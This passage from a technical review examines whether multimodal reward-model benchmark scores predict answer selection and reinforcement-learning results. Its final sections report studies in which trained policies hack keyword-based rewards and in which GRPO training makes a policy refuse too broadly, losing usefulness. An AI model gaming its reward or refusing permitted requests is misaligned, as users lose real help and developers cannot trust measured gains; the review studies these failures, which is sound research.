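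The F-Score may favor judges whose reasons resemble Gemini-3-Pro's, even if those judges are no better as guides for training. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, drawing partly on human comments for HelpSteer3, and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It also has the highest F-Score on two of the three benchmarks.

### Comparing advantages instead of verdicts

GRPO trains on advantages, so a more direct test is to compare the advantages a reward model produces with those that a trusted grader would produce. For $n$ answers sampled from the policy, with $A_i$ the advantage from the reward model and $A_i^*$ the advantage from the grader, both scaled as in GRPO, the correlation is

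$$\rho_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i A_i^*.$$

For the four answers to the chart question in the first section, the reward model's advantages were 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the answer checker's were 1, −1, 1 and −1. The correlation between the two sets is 0.45, although the reward model ranks the right answer higher in 75% of the right-wrong pairs.

If the policy writes the four answers equally often and training can adjust the probability of each separately, this number means that GRPO with the reward model initially raises true quality 45% as fast as GRPO with the checker. The same calculation gives 1 for model A and 0.82 for model B from the previous section, which explains why the policy improved 22% faster with A. Their pairwise accuracies, 100% and 67%, exaggerated the difference between the models.

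This test uses the policy's own answers and the size of the gaps between scores, both of which a fixed set of preference pairs leaves out. For an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the corresponding measure is the covariance, which also penalises a reward model whose scores are bunched together. The test needs a trusted grade for every sampled answer. A checker can grade answers automatically when a question has an answer key, but open-ended questions need expert graders. The result applies only to the policy that wrote the answers, so developers would have to repeat the test as training changes the policy.

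### What carries over to images

The difference between selection and training should carry over to multimodal reward models, because it comes from how the algorithms use scores. The warning about the range of reward models should carry over too. If a multimodal study finds a high correlation across a set that includes very poor reward models, that correlation may be little help in choosing between two good ones.

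These correlations don't carry over to multimodal benchmarks. Text benchmarks agreed closely on the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, but multimodal benchmarks can disagree sharply, as they did over GPT-5 and the reward model by Yang and colleagues. The choice of benchmark probably matters more with images than it did in these text experiments.

The advice on lineage could backfire, because a reward model built from the same vision-language model as the policy may misread a chart in the same way and reward the misreading. Text models can also share factual errors, but images add another source of shared error. To test this, researchers would need to train the same vision-language policy separately with reward models from its own family and from others, all of which judge the policy's answers with similar accuracy.

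Checking a judge's reasons looks more useful for images than for text. A judge can reject an answer that misreads a chart because the answer is too long, and pairwise accuracy still gives the judge full credit. An F-Score for image pairs would give it no credit if the reference explanation named the misread bar. But the model comparing the explanations would need a reliable account of what the image shows, and Gemini-3-Pro, which compared the explanations for text, was wrong on a fifth of the reasoning pairs in MMRB2.

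The findings on pair selection are easier to apply to multimodal benchmarks. If scores on pairs of a good and a middling answer also best predict reinforcement learning results for images, the most useful reasoning pairs would be those in which both answers are correct but one has faulty steps. MMRB2 already has enough of these pairs to report a separate score for them.

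## Do benchmark scores predict which sampled answer is best?

For text reward models, benchmark scores predicted Best-of-N results better than PPO results. VL-RewardBench and MMRB2 report a strong link for images too, with higher-scoring judges picking better answers. A later study of scalar reward models found almost no link.

### What the benchmark builders found

Both groups had policies generate eight answers to each question, had several judges each pick one, and compared the quality of the picks with the judges' benchmark scores.

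| | VL-RewardBench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Six | Seven |
| Policies | Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | A stronger and a weaker one for each task |
| Way of picking | Comparisons in pairs | Knockout tournament |
| Tests | MMMU-Pro | GenAI-Bench, GEdit-Bench, ISG-Bench, EMMA |
| Pearson correlation | 0.946 for Qwen2-VL, 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision | Above 0.8 for every task and policy |

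Of the four MMRB2 tests, only EMMA consists of reasoning questions about images; the other three involve generated images. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA rose from 32% to 45%. As precautions, Hu and colleagues left GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 out of the judges, because such tests often use these models for grading, and removed all ISG-Bench pairs from MMRB2 before comparing its scores with results on ISG-Bench.

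In a knockout tournament among eight answers, the best one has to win three rounds. A judge that favours it with probability $p$ in each round selects it with probability $p^3$, which is 22% for $p = 0.6$ and 51% for $p = 0.8$. Selection can therefore magnify differences in pairwise accuracy.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between tasks within its own benchmark, Omni-RewardBench. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks, including audio and 3D objects, with a written criterion for each pair. Reward models that did well on one task tended to do well on similar tasks, but these correlations don't measure whether the models pick good answers from a set of samples.

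### How much six judges can show

The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ judges starts from Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With six judges, a correlation of $r = 0.914$ has a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.99. Fisher's transformation gives $z = 1.55$ with a standard error of 0.58, so the interval for $z$ is 0.42 to 2.68, which converts back to that range of correlations. For $r = 0.946$, the interval is 0.58 to 0.99. A correlation of exactly 0.8 over the seven MMRB2 judges would have an interval of 0.12 to 0.97. These intervals are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed data.

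The results for different policies don't narrow the intervals as much as independent experiments would. Both VL-RewardBench correlations come from the same six judges and the same questions, so a judge that happened to suit MMMU-Pro would raise both. Malik and colleagues note that, for text, such a correlation also depends on which downstream tasks the researchers choose.

The previous section's warning about a wide range of reward models applies here too. The sixteen judges in the original VL-RewardBench tests scored between 28% and 67% overall, a much wider range than a developer usually chooses from. Let $u$ be the spread of scores in the narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the original one. If the same straight-line relationship and the same scatter hold in both, the correlation in the narrower group is

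$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.914$ and a quarter of the spread, the correlation $r'$ is 0.49. It drops because similar judges differ less than weak and strong ones do, so the same scatter is now large relative to the differences between judges.

### Judges that can solve the question

A judge can get many preference pairs right by solving the question and comparing the final answers with its own. It can use the same method to pick a right answer out of eight samples. General ability could therefore produce a high correlation even if skill at assessing other models' answers contributed nothing.

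The VL-RewardBench experiment is especially open to this explanation, because some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, the test used for Best-of-N. Li, Wei and colleagues don't mention removing those pairs before calculating the correlation, a step Hu and colleagues took for ISG-Bench. But reasoning pairs make up only a quarter of the benchmark, so shared questions are probably less important than shared ability. Li, Wei and colleagues interpret the correlation with MMMU-Pro as a sign that stronger vision-language models make better judges.

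Suppose that a judge's own accuracy at answering questions correlates at 0.95 with its benchmark score and at 0.95 with the improvement it brings in Best-of-N. These values are invented. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.90$ between the benchmark and the improvement. Write $r_{BG}$ for the observed correlation between benchmark and gain, and $r_{BC}$ and $r_{GC}$ for their correlations with ability. The correlation that remains among judges of equal ability is

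$$\frac{r_{BG} - r_{BC}\,r_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BC}^2)(1-r_{GC}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{BG} = 0.914$, this comes to 0.12. The ViLBench study provides some evidence against such a strong role for ability. Its seven models' skill at answering questions was almost unrelated to their skill at selecting answers, although they scored individual steps instead of comparing whole answers.

If a developer only wants to know whether GPT-5 will pick better answers than GPT-4o, it doesn't matter that their ability to solve the questions explains the difference. But a judge that can solve a question could also answer it directly, without eight samples from a weaker policy. To measure what selection adds, researchers would have to report each judge's own accuracy alongside the accuracy of its picks. Ability also doesn't help compare reward models that share the same underlying model.

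### Scalar heads on a frozen model

Li, Fan and colleagues studied that case. Their scalar reward models, described in the first section, add one learned vector to an unchanged Qwen3-VL. Two heads on the same layer therefore receive the same information about an image and an answer, and the training pairs determine how each head uses it.

The chosen answers are captions from the web. A program makes the rejected ones by changing a colour, number, size or position in the caption, by replacing its ending with that of another caption, or by shuffling and dropping sentences. In a small share of the pairs, the rejected answer is another image's caption. Building about 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core.

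Write $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the averaged activations of a chosen and a rejected caption, and $w$ for the learned vector, so that the scores are $s^+ = w^\top h^+$ and $s^- = w^\top h^-$. A batch has $B = 8$ pairs, and the loss averages over all 64 ways of matching a chosen caption with a rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{B} \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta(s_i^+ - s_j^-)}\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed scale of 0.1. With a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large vectors, the loss has exactly one minimum, where

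$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\,d\big], \qquad d = h^+ - h^-.$$

Each comparison adds its difference $d$ to the vector, weighted by the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The head therefore learns whatever separates chosen from rejected captions in its training pairs. The formula idealises the training, because Li, Fan and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which can converge to a different vector.

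The training settings had little effect on accuracy. Choosing among 540 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and penalty changed accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 0.03 points, and no other change to the training recipe changed it by more than 1.4 points. Reading the activations from a middle layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points in a test on the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model. Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so they treat the other two benchmarks as the real test. With the largest Qwen3-VL they tried, the head scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o's published score.

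### What a benchmark total can hide

Li, Fan and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal total scores are equivalent. They split the edited captions using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then trained one head on edits that clearly lowered the match and another on edits that left it almost unchanged. Both heads used the 2B version of Qwen3-VL.

| | Edits that CLIP detects | Edits that CLIP misses |
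|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8% | 63.4% |

The 6.4-point gap on 749 hallucination pairs is larger than the sampling margin of about 4.4 points for two independent scores. The reasoning gap is in the opposite direction but is borderline, because there are fewer than half as many pairs. On the 4B model, the head trained on detectable edits led by 4.4 points on hallucination and by 1.6 points on the five categories.

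CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, and the captions average 150 words. The edit comes after the 77th token in 43% of the pairs, and all the edits that "CLIP misses" are in these pairs. The two heads may therefore differ because one learned from edits near the start of a caption and the other from edits near the end. The difference appeared in the category scores on one benchmark but not in the total score on another.

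The five categories in the table leave out the short visual questions and the bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped the bias questions after finding that the heads were responding to length.

| Head | Bias questions | All released pairs | Five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 99.8% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| 8B | 18.7% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

In repeated short training runs, the 2B heads tended to give longer answers lower scores (correlation −0.57), while the 8B heads tended to give them higher scores (+0.44). The 2B heads again did much better on the bias questions, so chance differences between runs don't explain the gap. These questions make up 508 of the 4,711 released pairs (11%), so an 81-point advantage on them adds 8.7 points to the total, enough to give the weaker head the higher total score.

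The two thirds of caption edits that leave the length unchanged don't teach a head to ignore length, because a pair of equally long captions carries no information about how to score length. The other comparisons in the batch involve captions of different images, which differ in length, and nothing in the loss makes those differences cancel.

The head that scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench was trained to prefer human captions to the policy's, and it had learned to recognise human authorship. That skill should have been useless on the benchmark, where models wrote both answers in each pair, yet the head preferred the wrong answer in nearly two thirds of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score would raise its accuracy to 64% without teaching it anything about images. The low benchmark score was a valid warning in this case, because the head picked captions with invented objects more often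 than random choice did, for both policies and both sets of prompts.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

Li, Fan and colleagues then tested how well the heads pick the best answer from a sample. The 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL served as policies and wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. The table covers 500 difficult questions that Claude wrote about photographs.

| Way of choosing | VL-RewardBench | Correct picks, 2B policy | Correct picks, 8B policy |
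|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained 2B model, by probability | 56.9% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Caption-edit head, 2B | 67.9% | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Caption-edit head, 8B | 68.2% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect choice | | 94.0% | 88.4% |

Majority vote picks the most common final answer among the sixteen. The untrained model picks the answer it assigns the highest probability. A perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever the sixteen include one.

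The 2B head beat the untrained model by 11 points on the benchmark but by only 1.6 points at choosing among the 8B policy's answers, and the confidence interval for that smaller lead includes zero. This is stronger evidence against using the benchmark as a guide than the comparison between the two heads. The heads are level on VL-RewardBench, so there is no reason from that score to expect either to select better. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the 8B head leads by more than 5 points, yet it did worse on the 8B policy's answers, by 18 questions out of 500. On the 2B policy's answers the 8B head did better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that benchmark rank doesn't predict the gain from selection in either direction.

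Captions have no final answer to vote on. Li, Fan and colleagues measured them with CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with those annotated in the photograph. The figures below are the share of chosen captions that name at least one absent object, averaged over two policies and two sets of prompts.

| Way of choosing a caption | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Head trained on human against model captions | 42.3% |
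| Caption-edit head, 8B | 39.7% |
| Random | 39.1% |
| No choice: one caption, always taking the likeliest next word | 37.1% |
| Head retrained on the policies' own answers | 32.1% |
| Perfect choice | 7.7% |

The caption-edit head was no better than random choice at finding a truthful caption, although it was trained to detect false details. A further test by Li, Fan and colleagues helps explain why. They added false copies of real captions, most with a single error, to the sixteen. Every scorer ranked the original above its false copy at least 93% of the time, but the error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores among the captions for one image.

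Two separately written captions differ in many ways that affect their scores, whereas in an edited pair everything except the error is the same and cancels out. If the rest of the score varies normally and independently from caption to caption, the caption with the extra error scores lower only 58% of the time when the penalty is 0.3 standard deviations, and 78% of the time when it is 1.1. A reward model can therefore be highly accurate on minimal edits and still be poor at selecting the best sampled caption. The policy's real mistakes may also look unlike the program's edits, which would weaken the signal further.

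The untrained model's success with false copies also overstates its ability to detect errors. When an edit kept the caption true, the model still preferred the original 91% of the time, so it was penalising almost any change. The 2B head preferred the original 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected when both captions are true.

### Retraining on the policy's own mistakes

Li, Fan and colleagues next replaced the edited captions with the policies' own answers. They labelled these samples using answer keys and CHAIR, then made each training pair from a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Of the 3,462 pairs, 70% came from MathVista and MMMU questions and the rest from captions.

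Choosing captions with the retrained 2B head reduced the share with an invented object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's single caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). A version trained without pairs from one set of captioning prompts still reduced the share by 4.1 points on that set. The improvement is about a sixth of what a perfect choice would achieve. On the question-answering prompts, the retrained head selected answers about as well as the 8B caption-edit head.

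This head scores lower on VL-RewardBench than the 2B head it replaced (61.5% against 67.9%). Its score fell even on the hallucination pairs, from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though it chose captions with fewer invented objects. Those pairs include descriptions with injected noise, which are more like edited captions than a policy's own mistakes.

Li, Fan and colleagues state that the retrained head scores lower on every reward benchmark, but their detailed results are mixed. On the reasoning pairs of MMRB2, the head's score rose from 53.3% to 53.9%. On the 4B model, further training the caption-edit head on 2,400 of the new kind of pairs raised its VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%, though the published results don't show whether that head also chose better captions. These results suggest that a better selector can have a lower benchmark score but doesn't have to.

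The same approach worked for generated pictures. On 160 difficult prompts, a randomly chosen picture matched the prompt 76.5% of the time, according to an object detector. Choosing with a retrained 8B head raised this rate by 5.4 points (interval 0.5 to 10.3), while choosing with a 2B head trained only on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

The main weakness of the captioning result is that CHAIR provided both the training labels and the test. CHAIR covers a fixed list of everyday objects, so a head can do well by choosing captions that mention fewer of them. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish that accuracy improves in general or that the captions remain as informative. They also worked with only two families of models, used small linear heads in the selection tests, and ran each of those tests once. One family of language models both wrote and checked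 the difficult questions.

They did not run full reinforcement learning, but they did run one round of DPO on pairs of the 2B policy's own answers. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8B caption-edit head, to 41.4% with pairs labelled by answer keys and CHAIR, and to 41.2% with random pairs. The head's advantage may come partly from length, since only its pairs made captions noticeably shorter, by 7%. As a share of all object mentions, invented objects fell furthest with the labelled pairs, from 8.3% to 7.3%. Because random pairs produced most of the drop in affected captions, the experiment is weak evidence on whether a better reward model trains a better policy.

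### Why the results differ

The judges in the VL-RewardBench and MMRB2 studies are general-purpose models that differ in size, training and ability. A judge that can barely follow a solution will do badly both on a benchmark and at selecting answers, while GPT-5 will do well at both. The caption-edit heads have similar scores and the same kind of underlying model, so they lack most of the variation that produced the high correlations. A weak correlation among them is consistent with a strong one across a wider group, as the range formula above shows.

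The untrained model trailed the 2B head by 11 points on the benchmark but nearly matched it in selecting answers, a difference that range alone doesn't explain. Part of the benchmark gap may arise because some test pairs resemble the edits the head was trained on. Learning to spot such edits raises the benchmark score but doesn't help much with a policy's real mistakes.

The benefit of a reward model also depends on the answers it chooses from. On the difficult questions, the 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, and on average 85% of its sixteen answers agreed. Majority vote therefore scored about the same as picking at random, and the 2B head beat majority vote by 10.8 points. On MathVista and MMMU, agreement was a better sign of correctness, and majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A reward model with a high benchmark score can therefore help a lot with one policy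 and help less than majority vote, which needs no reward model, with another.

Li, Wei and colleagues report gains over the policy's ordinary accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but they don't compare those gains with a majority vote. A vote might have produced some of the 16.8-point improvement that LLaVA-OneVision got with GPT-4o as the judge. Li, Fan and colleagues include a majority vote but don't test a general-purpose judge such as GPT-4o. Testing both kinds of reward model on the same sampled answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the reward models and how much from the answers.

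## What happens when a vision-language policy is trained on the reward

Most papers that train a vision-language policy on a learned reward do so to show that their own reward model works. The IXC-2.5-Reward paper uses its model with PPO to train a chat model, and reports better instruction following and open-ended dialogue. The Skywork-VL-Reward paper uses its model to build preference pairs for Mixed Preference Optimization, a method related to DPO, and reports better multimodal reasoning.

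Such a result shows that a policy can learn something useful from the reward model, but not that a reward model with a lower benchmark score would have done worse, because nobody trained the same policy on one. Adding a second reward model helps only a little. With two, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is always 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), and even a worthless benchmark would give the better model the higher score half the time.

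### BaseReward against R1-Reward

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) test a scalar reward model of the same name alongside R1-Reward, a judge that compares two answers at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for one epoch, sampling eight answers to each question about perception, charts or reasoning. Because the questions had answer keys, they also tried an exact-match reward and a hybrid. R1-Reward needed 56 comparisons per question to judge every pair of answers in both orders, and much of the training time went on waiting for its judgments.

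| Reward used in training | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench | Policy on MathVista | Policy on WildVision | Policy, mean of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | | 61.8 | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9% | 82.2% | 61.2 | 51.4 | 59.2 |
| BaseReward | 82.2% | 72.8% | 60.9 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Exact match | | | 63.1 | 46.4 | 58.5 |
| Hybrid | | | 64.3 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

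In the scores Zhang and colleagues published, the policy trained with BaseReward beat the one trained with R1-Reward on seven of nine tests and was slightly behind on MathVista and MMBench, although they write that BaseReward won on every test. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, training with either learned reward left the policy's score just below where it started. The changes were less than a point, well within sampling error for 1,000 questions, so neither reward model measurably improved mathematical reasoning.

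The two reward models ranked in the same order on VL-RewardBench as in the average training result, but in the opposite order on Multimodal RewardBench. Much of R1-Reward's lead on the second benchmark comes from code, where it scored 79.6% and BaseReward scored 50.3%, and none of the policy's tests involved writing code. On mathematics the two scored about the same (83.1% and 82.7%). This fits the earlier advice to match the benchmark's tasks to the training questions, but two reward models are too few to confirm it. BaseReward's reasoning score on VL-RewardBench could also be either 81.8% or 68.6%, because R1-Reward's general and reasoning scores are swapped between two tables in the paper.

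The hybrid reward did best, or tied for best, on eight of the nine scores. It is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the answer key},\\ \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is BaseReward's score. For the four answers to the chart question in the first section, the hybrid gives 1 to both correct answers, 0.73 to the misreading and 0.27 to the sum of the bars. The misreading's advantage falls from +0.45 to −0.06, while each correct answer gets +0.84 and the sum gets −1.61. Unlike an exact match, the hybrid still ranks the answers when all of them are wrong. However, a wrong answer that the reward model scores at 3 earns 0.95, almost as much as a correct one.

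### Scoring answers together or one at a time

Yang and colleagues compare two ways of scoring with the same underlying model, Molmo2-4B. One reward model reads each answer alone and learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other reads the question and all $N$ answers as one sequence and gives each answer a score $r_i$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}},$$

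which is the Bradley-Terry loss when $N = 2$. Each answer's score can take account of the answers before it in the sequence, though the first answer gets its score without reference to the rest.

They then trained Molmo2-4B itself with GRPO on open-ended prompts, with four sampled answers per prompt.

| | Before training | Joint scoring | Single scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: VL-RewardBench, macro | | 62.1% | 57.7% |
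| Reward model: Multimodal RewardBench | | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward model: MM-RLHF benchmark | | 88.8% | 64.7% |
| Reward model: best of four, images | | 52.5% | 41.2% |
| Policy: WildVision win rate | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| Policy: LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| Policy: MMHal, out of 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The reward model with the higher benchmark scores produced the better policy on all three open-ended tests. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so the WildVision result is stronger evidence. But WildVision is a favourable test, because the reward models' training data included human votes from it. On 24 standard tests, including MMMU and MathVista, joint scoring preserved the policy's performance, so it improved open-ended answers more than reasoning.

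The benchmark scores above are for reward models trained on 73,000 samples. A joint model trained on all 436,000 samples scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. Yang and colleagues don't specify which version they used to train the policy.

Training was also much less stable with single scoring. Some runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the policy's own weights. A higher rank means larger matrices.

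| Scoring | What was trained | Learning rate | Drift penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Everything but the image encoder | 0.00001 | 0.05 | Gains in the table above |
| Single | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Stable; results in the table above |
| Single | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Exclamation marks in reply to every input |
| Single | Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
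| Single | Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision 53.4% |

No run with single scoring used the joint run's settings, which were a learning rate of 0.00001 and a drift penalty of 0.05. The two single-scoring runs that collapsed had a weaker penalty, which makes reward hacking easier, but also a lower learning rate, which usually makes training steadier. The joint model may be the more robust reward, but showing this would require a single-scoring run with the joint run's settings.

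Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to joint scoring, which compares answers, whereas the single model gives each answer an absolute score. But GRPO makes the single model's scores comparative too. If joint scoring helps, it probably does so by measuring small differences between answers to the same question more accurately.

Yang and colleagues ran GRPO only with the Molmo2 pair of reward models. Their second pair, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, would have made a sharper test because neither model scored higher on every benchmark. Single scoring did better on all three pairwise image benchmarks, with 67.4% against 63.6% on VL-RewardBench. Joint scoring did better on the image benchmark with four answers, by 58.8% to 49.6%, and on both video benchmarks. Training a policy on each would have shown which kind of benchmark better predicted the results in that case.

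### A correlation from robots

No published study seems to train one vision-language policy on many reward models for reasoning answers and correlate the results with their benchmark scores. The nearest equivalent concerns robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use vision-language models to watch a video of a robot's attempt at a task and grade its progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The policy is a controller that moves the robot. Accuracy is the mean absolute error over $N$ attempts,

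$$\text{MAE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|,$$

where $r_i$ is the true grade and $\hat r_i$ the reward model's. Lower is better.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared versions of a Qwen2.5-VL reward model from several stages of its training, including the untrained one. They measured each version's error on held-out attempts, then used it to train a controller on three tasks. The reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the controller's final performance.

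That is direct evidence that a more accurate reward can train a better policy. But the reward models range from untrained to fully trained, so the correlation may not help much in choosing between good ones, as in the text experiments with flipped labels. The held-out attempts also came from the same simulated tasks as the training, so they matched it more closely than a public benchmark could.

A reward model trained to output only success or failure produced much worse controllers than one trained to output progress grades. The simulator's true success signal worked well, so the difficulty was in learning that signal.

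Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward, and tested each result in 20 trials.

| Reward | Error on the benchmark | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model did better on both tasks, by margins larger than chance would usually produce in 20 trials. But this is again a single comparison of two reward models, out of the 22 on the benchmark.

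The benchmark's overall error may also exaggerate some differences between models. Most available robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out or by cutting the video short. When they left these failures out of the training data, their four-billion-parameter model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on real attempts graded by people barely changed (0.806 with the artificial failures, 0.797 without). A policy in training produces real failures, so the large gap in overall error might have little effect on the policy's training. They did not train a robot with the ablated model, so this is untested.

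The correlation may not carry over well to written answers. A video shows whether the drawer is open, but a written solution may be wrong because of a single misread number. A robot arm also can't raise its grade with confident wording or extra detail, as a language model might. And the robot study's error measure covers the absolute grade of each attempt, not just which of two attempts ranks higher. The study is more useful as a template for the missing experiment on written answers, which would include more reward models of similar quality.

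### Rewards that invite hacking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions that a policy should either answer or, if the request is risky, refuse. They used three automatic rewards:

- The outcome-only reward scores the structure of the output and strongly favours refusals.
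- The answer-aware reward adds a search for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gives credit for naming things in the image and penalises invented ones, again by keyword.

None of these is a trained reward model, so they have no benchmark scores. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged true quality.

Write $y$ for the policy's answer after reinforcement learning and $y_0$ for its answer before, when it had only had supervised fine-tuning. Let $r$ be the training reward, and let $s$ and $s_0$ be the judge's quality scores for $y$ and $y_0$, from 0 to 10. The three main measures are

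$$\text{RHR} = P(y \text{ is hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(y \text{ is hacking} \mid r(y) > r(y_0)\big), \qquad \text{ROG} = \mathbb{E}[s - s_0].$$

The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all answers that the judge classifies as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is this share calculated only over answers whose reward went up. The reward-oracle gap (ROG) is the average change in quality and, despite its name, doesn't include the reward.

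| Reward hacking rate, clear-cut questions | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked the reward less, as did policies trained with the answer-aware reward. But under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B policy's answers were worse than before training. Average quality can hide these declines. With the answer-aware reward, the 8B policy's average was almost unchanged (+0.01), although 41.7% of its answers got worse. Ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate, to 48.1% for the 2B policy with the outcome-only reward.

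In several settings, NRFR was higher than RHR, and Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are hacking, and that the reward rose on 40 questions, 20 of them with hacking answers. RHR is then 30% and NRFR 50%, so the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. But NRFR is the same whether or not the earlier answers to those 20 questions were already bad. If 15 of them were, training created only five new failures. The falls in average quality are better evidence of harm. Under the outcome-only reward, they were 0.98 points for the 2B policy and 0.64 for the 32B one.

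Adding visual evidence made the reward worse at every size, because a policy can mention objects without using them in its reasoning. On chart questions, where the evidence was checked by a vision-language judge instead of a keyword search, adding it lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different questions. In addition, the chart experiment included the evaluation judge in the reward, which could favour the policy trained on it.

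The hacking rate also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else, the rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. RLOO may be more vulnerable partly because it makes larger updates. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives that answer an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it 2.6. DAPO's hacking rate fell from 67.2% with the 2B policy to 45.5% with the 8B policy.

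A benchmark can detect a reward model's preference for refusals only if it contains pairs in which refusing is the worse answer. In the bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, refusing is the better answer, so a reward model that favours refusals could do very well on them.

### Safer answers that help less

A similar problem appeared in training on human preference data. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, trained Qwen3-VL policies on 30,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and 9,369 about safety. One of their tests, SIUO, has 167 questions whose risk comes from the combination of image and text. GPT-4.1 graded whether each answer was safe, effective, or both.

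| Policy | Training | Safe | Effective | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 43.1% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| 2B | PPO | 72.5% | 23.4% | 3.6% |
| 2B | GRPO | 67.7% | 28.1% | 5.4% |
| 4B | None | 43.7% | 92.2% | 40.7% |
| 4B | PPO | 50.3% | 88.0% | 43.1% |
| 4B | GRPO | 70.7% | 24.0% | 9.6% |
| 8B | None | 51.5% | 87.4% | 41.9% |
| 8B | PPO | 52.1% | 85.4% | 43.7% |
| 8B | GRPO | 61.5% | 54.1% | 32.1% |

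On SIUO, GRPO made the 4B policy much safer but far less useful. Zou and colleagues suggest that it learned to refuse too broadly. Without the SIUO results, the policy would have appeared safer with no loss of ability. It gained 17.5 points on MM-SafetyBench and 1.0 on WildVision, and it also improved on both versions of MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills.

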